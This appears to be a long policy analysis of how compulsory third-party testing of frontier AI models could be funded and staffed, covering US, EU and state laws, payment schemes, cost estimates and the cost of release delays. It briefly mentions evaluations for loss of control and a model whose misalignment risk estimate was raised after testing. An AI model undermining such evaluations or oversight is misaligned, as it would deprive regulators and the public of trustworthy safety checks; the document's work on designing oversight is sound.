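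Obernolte thought the figure was too low. According to Roll Call, he proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove the cap on technical experts, then withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the centre needed. The committee's Republican chairman also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million. Uncertainty about the amount and concern for the bill's chances were therefore greater obstacles on the committee than opposition to the centre.

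On 4 June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a wider draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft also authorises $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to a company's blog post (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026, *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*). Tying the money to the override makes the funding harder to pass, because many people who want a stronger testing centre also want to keep the state laws.

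Support for more funding extends beyond Congress. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, including universities, software companies and EleutherAI, asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the centre (ARI, 2026). The Institute for Progress was also among them, so the think tank is campaigning for this money as well as being the source of an estimate. ABC News reported that OpenAI had also asked policymakers for more money for the centre.

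Congress has moved slowly on NIST's funding for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill that funds NIST by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its own funding bills on 12 November, and its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the amounts for 2027 as still unsettled in November, and stopgap funding for the government runs out on 11 December.

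Even if Congress funded the full version tomorrow, the centre could not spend the money well at once. If it has about 22 people now and adds 34 a year, as NIST proposes for 2027, it would take almost five years to reach 185. A gradual budget increase would suit the supply of evaluators better than a single jump to $84 million, provided Congress committed to it early enough for senior people to believe the jobs would last.

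The administration could find some money without Congress. IFP suggests moving funds from NIST's laboratories, drawing on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, selling tests to other agencies, or borrowing staff from them. The laboratories are the largest of these sources, but according to Gates and Szakal, both the administration and the House committee proposed cutting their funding from $843.9 million in 2026 to less than $730 million. Raising the centre's budget from $27 million to $84 million this way would take about another 8% from everything else the laboratories do. The fund for one-off expenses could pay for equipment or a first set of tasks, but it would be a poor way to pay permanent staff.

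IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and charities could fund activities such as fellowships. That would help with recruitment. Few people would object to money from a charity, but money from an AI developer would be harder to accept, because the centre might have to report that that developer's model was dangerous.

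## Which laws call for outside testing and who would pay

Where a law or code provides for an outside check on a frontier developer, the developer usually chooses and pays the checker, a conflict of interest that lawmakers have mostly accepted. The checks are also narrower than their names suggest. Neither US federal law nor the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois require a developer to let outsiders test a model before release. The EU comes closest, but its rule is in a code that developers can decline to sign.

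| Law or order | Developer's own tests | Disclosure | Outside check | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compulsory | To the regulator | Regulator may test; otherwise none | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Compulsory for signatories | To the regulator, with some publication | Outside testing, with two exceptions | No |
| California SB 53 | Those promised in the developer's own plan | Public | None | No |
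| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Public | None | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Public | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | None | Voluntary | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | None | Voluntary government testing | Expressly ruled out |

### The European rule and its exceptions

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act itself doesn't require developers to use outside testers.

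The Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer doesn't need an outside test if the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It may also proceed without one if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

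Both exceptions could apply often. Developers already clear some models by comparing them with earlier ones, and could use the same reasoning to skip the outside test. The shortage of evaluators makes the second exception easy to meet honestly, which weakens the rule most when evaluators are busy.

Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but can try to show that it complies in another way.

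The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and order a dangerous model off the market. But a developer only has to file its safety report by the time it releases a model, and does not have to wait for a response before release.

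### Disclosure in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

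The law requires developers to run the tests they promise in their own plans, but it doesn't prescribe any particular test. A developer breaks the law if its plan promises a hacking test on every new model and it skips one, but a review by the company's own staff is enough if that is all the plan promises. The plan must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess risks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a "self-described policy commitment" rather than a duty to be audited.

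An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee lists three other California bills that lost similar clauses. Business groups had argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. This was a fair description, but few firms have a reason to build such a profession unless audits are compulsory.

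In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies then check their claims. Singer and colleagues concede that California still has to strengthen these checks.

New York's law is very similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved a negotiated amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original bill included outside auditors, but the final one does not (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amended text requires a large developer to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a new model (New York State Senate, *Responsible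 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), so a developer that used none can comply by disclosing that.

### What the Illinois audit covers

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year.

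The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of the developer, not compulsory testing of its models. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on safety plans and public reports, and assesses internal controls, such as whether senior staff have the power to carry out the plan. The developer must provide the materials reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted documents, but the law doesn't mention a right to run the model.

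Suppose a developer's plan promises to test every new model on the 100 broken login programs. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and reported the score honestly. The developer has complied even if the scaffold was weak or 100 programs were too few. The audit should catch a developer that skips or misreports its own tests, which voluntary testing often can't, but it will do much less about a bad plan.

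Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the audit with those that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms, which also hire their own auditors.

Illinois allows the developer to require that the auditor work on its premises, and to forbid copying or even note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The penalty for failing to have an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a developer with the minimum revenue of $500 million, the first penalty would be no more than 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it would be trivial.

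The revenue limit also means that a well-funded start-up with almost no sales could train a model above the computing threshold without needing an audit, although its model might be as dangerous as a large company's.

Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors often lack knowledge of AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or financial independence.

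### California's voluntary verifiers

Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by 2028, a way of designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The agency must also write rules for suspending these auditors for misconduct, conflicts of interest or poor security.

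Under the final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage a verifier or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the bill sponsor's scheme as voluntary.

An earlier draft gave developers a strong reason to take part. If an approved body had certified a developer's model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care (bill history in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The person suing could have challenged that presumption, but would have started at a disadvantage. In the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. This weakens the incentive to be audited and the incentive to find an easy auditor, since a certificate no longer provides much legal protection.

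The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only people and firms on a state register may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An evaluator that only measures a model's hacking ability would probably not need to register.

Registered auditors can't assess their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. They must also report what they were unable to examine, which would be useful in any test of a model. The limits on auditors working for the companies they audit became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred them from such jobs for 12 months after the audit, while the final one only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Experts do move between these roles. One of the writers of *Trust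 but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The register could be expensive for auditors if few of them sign up. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. The law caps fees at the cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover it, so the state can keep fees lower by subsidising the register.

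Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with more required audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

### The federal order and the pending bills

Executive Order 14409 created the classified hacking benchmark and the voluntary framework for early access. Its official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so compulsory testing would probably need an act of Congress.

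The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, but sets no minimum. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The order creates no fee, and its work depends on available appropriations, so taxpayers pay for the government's side of the tests.

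The American Leadership in AI Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced in April 2026, would give the US testing centre a legal basis for six years. The bill (Bill Sponsor, *American Leadership in AI Act*, 2026) gives the centre no power to demand data from companies, and it bars federal, state and local agencies from using what a company shares with the centre to regulate that company. This protection would make developers more willing to cooperate, but agencies could not use a developer's data to regulate it even if a voluntary test showed that its model could help make a biological weapon.

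The wider draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan goes much further. According to the California Assembly committee, it would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's safety plan, monitoring and precautions were adequate. That second task improves on the Illinois audit, because a verifier could criticise a developer for a weak plan even if the developer had followed it. The testing centre would license the verifiers, review their findings, and refer cases to the Attorney General. However, the draft's three-year override of state AI laws could stop the Illinois audit before it begins.

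### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for more than any of these bills would impose. In an essay in June 2026, he compared frontier models with aircraft and called for every model above a computing threshold to undergo compulsory testing by a qualified outside body. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

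Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. Under it, evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models, and publish a review stating where they disagreed with the company. The developer could stop them from revealing confidential information but generally not from criticising the company. This would solve much of the problem METR faced with OpenAI, which could edit the report.

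In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei extended the plan to earlier stages of development. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training as well as release. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Controls on training would cover internal prototypes such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

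David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest companies, bends regulation to its own advantage. The charge is plausible in one respect. A large developer can spread the fixed cost of testing over billions of dollars in sales and already employs people who can do it, while a new competitor has neither advantage. Large companies can also influence the standards. SB 813, for example, requires the working groups that help write its criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies.

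But the charge is weaker as an argument against testing in general. Amodei's rules would apply above a computing threshold, so most small companies would be exempt, and a wait between models would affect the leading companies first. The rules would also let the government block Anthropic's own products. Amodei's motives can't show whether testing is good or bad policy. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by preventing developers from choosing their evaluators or setting the pass mark, and by keeping fees at a level a new company can afford.

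Aircraft certification also shows the risk that a legally required approval system will leave the regulator dependent on the company for most of what it knows. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Investigators criticised how this worked at Boeing after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

### Five ways to pay

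The source of the money affects whom an evaluator has to please. The ratings in this table assume that no extra safeguards apply.

| Who pays | Independence from developers | Scope for finding a lenient evaluator | Burden on small firms | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires the evaluator | Weak | Large | High | Depends on the next contract |
| Developer pays a regulator that assigns one | Good | Small | High | Varies with the number of models |
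| Pooled levy on developers | Good | Small if the regulator assigns | Depends on the formula | Good, but with few payers |
| General taxation | Strong | Small | None | Depends on each budget |
| Free model credits | Weak | Moderate | Low | Poor |

#### The developer hires the evaluator

Illinois prohibits financial interests between the developer and its auditor, as well as fees that depend on the audit's result. SB 813 has similar limits and lets verifiers charge "reasonable market rates". These rules stop a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but it can still hire someone else the year after a bad one.

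An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes factories that had to hire their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

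The reform changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the assignment alone contributed. Inspectors can also recheck smoke from a chimney more easily than a judgement about a model's tendencies. But AI evaluators have an even stronger reason to please developers, because they often need access from them as well as money.

A law that keeps this method could at least require multi-year contracts, make a developer publish its reasons for replacing an evaluator, and have a public body repeat a random sample of tests.

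#### The developer pays a regulator

American drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. In the 2026 fiscal year, an application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the drug-review programme. The company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot choose another federal agency. A small company can have the fee waived for its first application, but the drug still has to pass the same review. This is a better approach than the Illinois revenue limit, which exempts small developers from the audit itself. A start-up should get help paying to test a dangerous model, but the test should still be compulsory.

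Fees can still give an industry influence. Before Congress renews the FDA's fee programme every five years, the agency negotiates goals with the companies, including deadlines for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the analysis was right, reviewers were hurrying to keep a promise made to the companies that paid them. AI developers would probably ask for tight deadlines too, since a few weeks matter more in their business than in medicine.

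The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges each reactor an annual fee and bills a little over $300 an hour for work on applications. Hourly billing covers the cost of a difficult case, but applicants can't know the final bill in advance and pay more if the regulator is slow. Congress has therefore ordered a lower rate for companies developing advanced reactors. For AI, a fixed fee for the standard tests and an hourly charge for following up worrying results would be fairer than either alone.

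A regulator could collect such fees and assign the work to outside evaluators, as in Gujarat. Random assignment would be unwise when only a few groups can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The regulator could instead rotate qualified evaluators within each field and exclude anyone who had recently worked for the developer.

#### A levy shared among developers

New York and Illinois will both charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering their laws. The money will pay for each state's own office, not for testing. Neither fee clause specifies whether the shares will be equal or depend on revenue, which matters a great deal to a smaller company.

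Suppose a regulator needs $60 million a year from five developers whose revenues are $60 billion, $30 billion, $8 billion, $1.5 billion and $500 million. Equal shares would be $12 million each, or 2.4% of the smallest company's revenue. If each company instead paid 0.06% of its revenue, the smallest would pay $300,000 and the largest $36 million, which is 60% of the regulator's budget. The largest company could not legally withhold the money, but lawmakers would take its complaints about the cost seriously.

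Revenue is also an awkward measure because the state laws count the sales of affiliated companies, so Google's levy would depend mainly on its advertising sales. A levy based on the number and size of the models a developer trains would better match the work the developer creates for evaluators. It would need a small minimum charge so that the regulator could keep its staff in a year with few new models.

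Fees would be a less stable source of money for an AI regulator than for the FDA, because few companies train frontier models. The FDA collects fees from many drug companies, so losing one hardly affects it. If five AI developers paid equal shares and one stopped training frontier models, the other four would each have to pay 25% more to raise the same amount. A reserve fund worth a year of spending would give the regulator time to adjust.

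Anthropic's framework also suggests pooled or government funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. But a developer would still choose at least one of its evaluators, and that evaluator might go easy on it to be chosen again.

#### General taxation

Taxes fund the British and American institutes, so they have no customers to lose. The Federation of American Scientists wants assessors to work under government contracts for the same reason. Public funding also puts no burden on small firms and suits research that benefits everyone, such as writing new tests.

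The weakness of public funding is that it depends on the government of the day. A legislature can cut the budget, and officials can stop a public institute from publishing, as happened in the United States in June. Taxpayers would also pay to check the products of some of the world's richest companies. The FDA's system solves part of this by combining tax money with industry fees. The agency may collect the fees only if Congress also provides a minimum amount from taxes, so Congress can't simply replace public money with the industry's.

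#### Free model credits

Credits cost a developer less than their listed price, because that price includes its profit margin. They can be worth a great deal to an evaluator, as OpenAI's $400,000 of credits were to METR. But they can't be used to pay salaries, and a developer that gives them voluntarily can favour evaluators it likes or reduce the amount after a critical report. The American Leadership in AI Act would direct the testing centre to draw on computing resources from industry, among other sources, but wouldn't oblige any company to provide them.

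A law could remove most of this problem by making free access a condition of release. The regulator would decide how many tokens each test needed, and the developer would have to supply them to whichever evaluator the regulator chose. It would be sensible to add a levy on developers to pay the evaluators, and enough tax money for a public institute to repeat some of their tests. A developer would then pay most of the cost of testing its models without choosing who tested them.

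## What compulsory testing would add up to in staff, money and time

Before lawmakers can set a levy on developers, they need a rough idea of what compulsory testing would cost. IFP's budgets are for a voluntary centre with wider duties, so the estimate below is this reference's own calculation. It uses two formulas, so a reader who disagrees with an input can change it:

posts = models × staff-weeks per model / 44 + permanent posts

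yearly cost = posts × $350,000 + models × computing per model + human trials + other fixed costs

A person works 44 weeks a year after holidays, sickness and training. IFP's rate for a full-time post is $350,000.

### Counting the models

The count covers December 2025 to November 2026 and five American companies that would probably meet the thresholds in the state laws. Models launched together count as one release.

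| Developer | Releases | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | Eight by 22 September, then Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-5.2 in December 2025, six more by 22 September, then GPT-6.2 |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.8 Flash, and four versions of Gemini 4 |
| Meta | 1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| xAI | 1 | Grok 4.7 |
| **Total** | **25** | |

The September figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counts flagship models released since 1 January. Willison's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026) dates Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 to November 2025, just too early to count. The figures for Meta and xAI are almost certainly too low, since their models' version numbers suggest earlier releases during the year.

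A law could exempt minor updates, but version numbers are a poor way to identify them. Claude Opus 5 looked like a new generation, yet Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had released six weeks earlier. Fable 5.1 looked like a small update, but METR tested it and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. A better rule would be to give every release the same short test and exempt any that did no better than a model from the same developer that had already been through the full process. If that exempted half the releases, about 13 would remain.

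Including internal models raises the count. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. A law that applied only to general release could have left them untested for those four months, while some of Anthropic's partners were already using them. Adding one internal model per developer and five earlier releases from Meta and xAI brings the high count to 35.

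Including Chinese developers would more than double the number of models. 新智元 found at least 28 flagship models from ten of these developers in under nine months, or about 39 a year. The main estimate excludes these models because an American or European body couldn't count on early access to them, and many might fall below the computing threshold.

### A light regime and a heavy one

In the light regime, evaluators run a shared set of automated tests and review the developer's own evidence. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, is an example of such a review. Simula compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and assessed how open and verifiable the reporting was without testing the models.

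Five people working for two weeks would use 10 staff-weeks, in line with the British institute's 2024 estimate of one to two weeks for its lightest tests. The high figure of 25 staff-weeks leaves time to repair broken tasks and question the developer. The low computing figure pays for four tests the size of the login test, while the high figure lets evaluators run each test with three scaffolds at two effort settings.

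The heavy regime covers the four areas in Anthropic's proposal: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In the low case, three specialists spend four weeks on each area, and reporting takes another 12 staff-weeks. In the high case, five specialists spend eight weeks on each area, and reports and disputes take another 40 staff-weeks. The computing figures are based on 500 runs in each area, at 100 million tokens a run in the low case and a billion in the high case. Evaluators also run laboratory trials when a model is close to a biological threshold. The low case includes two trials a year at $1 million each, and the high case includes six at $2 million each.

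Permanent staff write and replace tasks, maintain the sandboxes, protect secrets and manage the work. Other fixed costs include software flaws, secure computing and outside task writers.

| | Light, low | Light, high | Heavy, low | Heavy, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models a year | 25 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| Staff-weeks per model | 10 | 25 | 60 | 200 |
| Computing per model | $30,000 | $185,000 | $230,000 | $2.3 million |
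| Permanent posts | 10 | 25 | 60 | 150 |
| Human trials | – | – | $2 million | $12 million |
| Other fixed costs | $1 million | $3 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| **Total posts** | **16** | **45** | **94** | **309** |
| **Total yearly cost** | **$7 million** | **$25 million** | **$46 million** | **$221 million** |

Many of these inputs are judgements, and the staff-weeks are especially uncertain because evaluators rarely publish them. Each regime's low total combines all the low inputs and its high total combines all the high ones, so the true cost is more likely to lie between the two. The totals exclude the developers' own staff, who would have to set up access and answer questions.

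Amodei also wants evaluators placed permanently inside each company, and reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with some. Placing four at each of the five developers would add 20 posts and $7 million a year to any of the totals.

### The assumptions that matter most

The next table starts from the low version of the heavy regime, at $46 million, and raises one input at a time to its high value.

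| Input raised | Extra posts | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per model | 0 | $52 million |
| Permanent posts | 90 | $32 million |
| Staff-weeks per model | 80 | $28 million |
| Other fixed costs | 0 | $15 million |
| Human trials | 0 | $10 million |
| Number of models | 14 | $7 million |

Computing affects the total most, because a billion-token run costs ten times as much as a 100-million-token run. It is also the easiest cost to deal with, because the law could make developers supply the tokens. That would cut the high total from $221 million to $140 million for whoever funds the evaluators, but nothing similar would remove the need for staff.

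About three-fifths of the low-end total is fixed regardless of the number of models, so exempting 12 of the 25 releases as minor updates would save only about $8 million and 16 posts. At the high end, exempting 17 of 35 would save $66 million and 77 posts. Adding 39 Chinese models would cost $28 million to $152 million and take 53 to 177 people.

### Present capacity

Britain's institute has over 100 technical staff, roughly enough for the low end of the heavy regime, but only if it gave up most of its research. The US centre's 2026 allocation would pay for about 22 posts at IFP's rates, enough for the low end of the light regime and about half of what the high end would need.

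Tech Jack Solutions' *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Executive Order* reports that the US centre has done more than 40 pre-release evaluations. The post is a weak source, since it gets the order's date wrong. If the number is right, most of those evaluations must have been fairly light. Even spread over two years, 40 heavy evaluations at the low rate would have occupied 27 people, not counting any permanent staff.

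Developers also release models in clusters, a serious problem that yearly averages hide. In the first week of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed part of the rush to people returning from their summer holidays. By 22 September, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had launched three more between them, making seven launches in 22 days.

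If each of the seven had needed a four-week heavy test first, all the tests would have overlapped for about a week. Each test takes 15 people at the low rate, so together they would have needed 105. The low estimate includes only 34 people for this work, who would have taken about 12 weeks to finish all seven tests. Employing another 71 testers all year to cover such peaks would cost $25 million.

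### What a month's delay costs

Delaying a release could cost developers far more than the tests do. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a web-hosting company, showing that a model's use has a half-life of six weeks. If use halves every six weeks from a fixed date, even when the release is late, a 30-day delay removes about 39% of the use the model would otherwise have had. The developer loses less than that, since many customers will keep paying for its previous model. Vercel's customers may also switch models more readily than most.

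The revenue a company loses when testing delays a new model depends on how much the model would add to sales. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $3.7 billion a month. If a new model raised revenue by 5%, a month's delay would cost about $185 million, four times the low estimate for testing every covered model for a year. If it raised revenue by 1%, the delay would cost $37 million. Some of this loss comes from customers moving to a rival, and fewer would move if the law made every company wait.

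On these figures, understaffing a testing body would cost more overall than it saves. Extra testers for busy months would cost $25 million, which is less than Anthropic alone would lose from a month's wait, even at the 1% assumption.

Anthropic has already accepted some long delays voluntarily. Amodei believes that holding back the Mythos-class models until their safeguards were stronger "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was answering a critic of the company and had a reason to stress the sacrifice, but the four-month delay is on record.

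A second case is Anthropic, which has postponed training its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Investors seemed unworried. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's price is weak evidence about the cost of a delay.

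#### Thirty days, or sixty to ninety

The final US order gave the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is just enough for the 20 business days in the EU's Code and for the low version of the heavy regime, but too short for the high version, which needs eight weeks.

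A 30-day test need not delay a release by 30 days. Evaluators can work while the developer finishes its own tests and prepares the launch, as long as the model does not change much in the meantime. But they would have to start testing one model before finishing the previous one, because Anthropic's average interval between flagship models fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second half, by 新智元's count.

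Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days restricts only the use of a new model in AI research, so the developer could still sell it. The wait would therefore have little effect on immediate sales but would slow research. It would give evaluators enough time for an eight-week test before the developer used the model to help build its successor. It would not protect the public from misuse if the developer had already released the model.

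### What a delay buys

The most direct benefit of a delay is time to find and fix faults. Between February and June, Anthropic built stronger safeguards against hacking, while a small group of partners used the Mythos-class models for cyber defence. In October, the company judged that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had about eight months between Anthropic first having such models and a rival nearly matching them. A delay helps defenders less if a foreign developer will soon release an equally capable model without delaying it.

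Delays could also slow AI research done by AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if applied throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would put back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

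Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. Amodei had hoped in an earlier essay that slowing down might gain a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would not gain that much.

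The two results are not independent, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only much stronger models, so its effect could be smaller. The gain in time for testing and repairs is easier to predict and is probably the better argument for a wait.

### Whether testing is unaffordable or soon out of date

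In *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, Albergotti (2026) doubts that laws on AI testing can work. Frontier models have become so vast that people need other AI models to analyse them, and METR's investigation at OpenAI used $400,000 of tokens on a single incident. Albergotti also argues that such laws go out of date almost immediately, and prefers rules made by people who are willing to be wrong and change course.

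Developers as a group could afford compulsory testing. Spending $400,000 on tokens for each of 35 models would cost $14 million, far below the $80 million that the high estimate allows for computing. Anthropic could use 0.7% of its revenue from nine months to pay for the heavy regime for all five companies, even at the highest estimate. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. One heavy test would add about 1% to 8% to that, excluding its share of the fixed costs, and current models probably cost more to train.

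The argument is stronger for a small company. A developer with $500 million in revenue and two new models a year would pay up to $7.8 million, or 1.6% of its revenue, for the staff and computing to test them. An established business could afford that, but a start-up with hardly any sales would find it much harder.

The objection that testing costs too much is strongest for outside evaluators. The EvalEval survey found that academics, safety institutes and journalists are now limited by money before technical ability. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that comparing six models three times each on PaperBench would cost more than $150,000. An evaluator without industry or government funding can't do that often. Money is an obstacle under the present voluntary system, but a levy of well under 1% of the industry's revenue would cover most of the shortfall.

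Albergotti's point about outdated laws is stronger if a law names particular tests. A law could instead require testing and let a public body choose and replace the tests, and the estimate includes 60 to 150 permanent posts for this work. Releases are also speeding up, and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, has predicted a new model every day by early 2027. At 365 releases a year, light tests would take at least 83 people and heavy tests at least about 500, on top of the permanent staff. Heavy testing would then cost about $290 million a year, which the industry could still afford, but few countries could find that many evaluators. The law would have to reserve heavy tests for models that did better than any the developer had already submitted.

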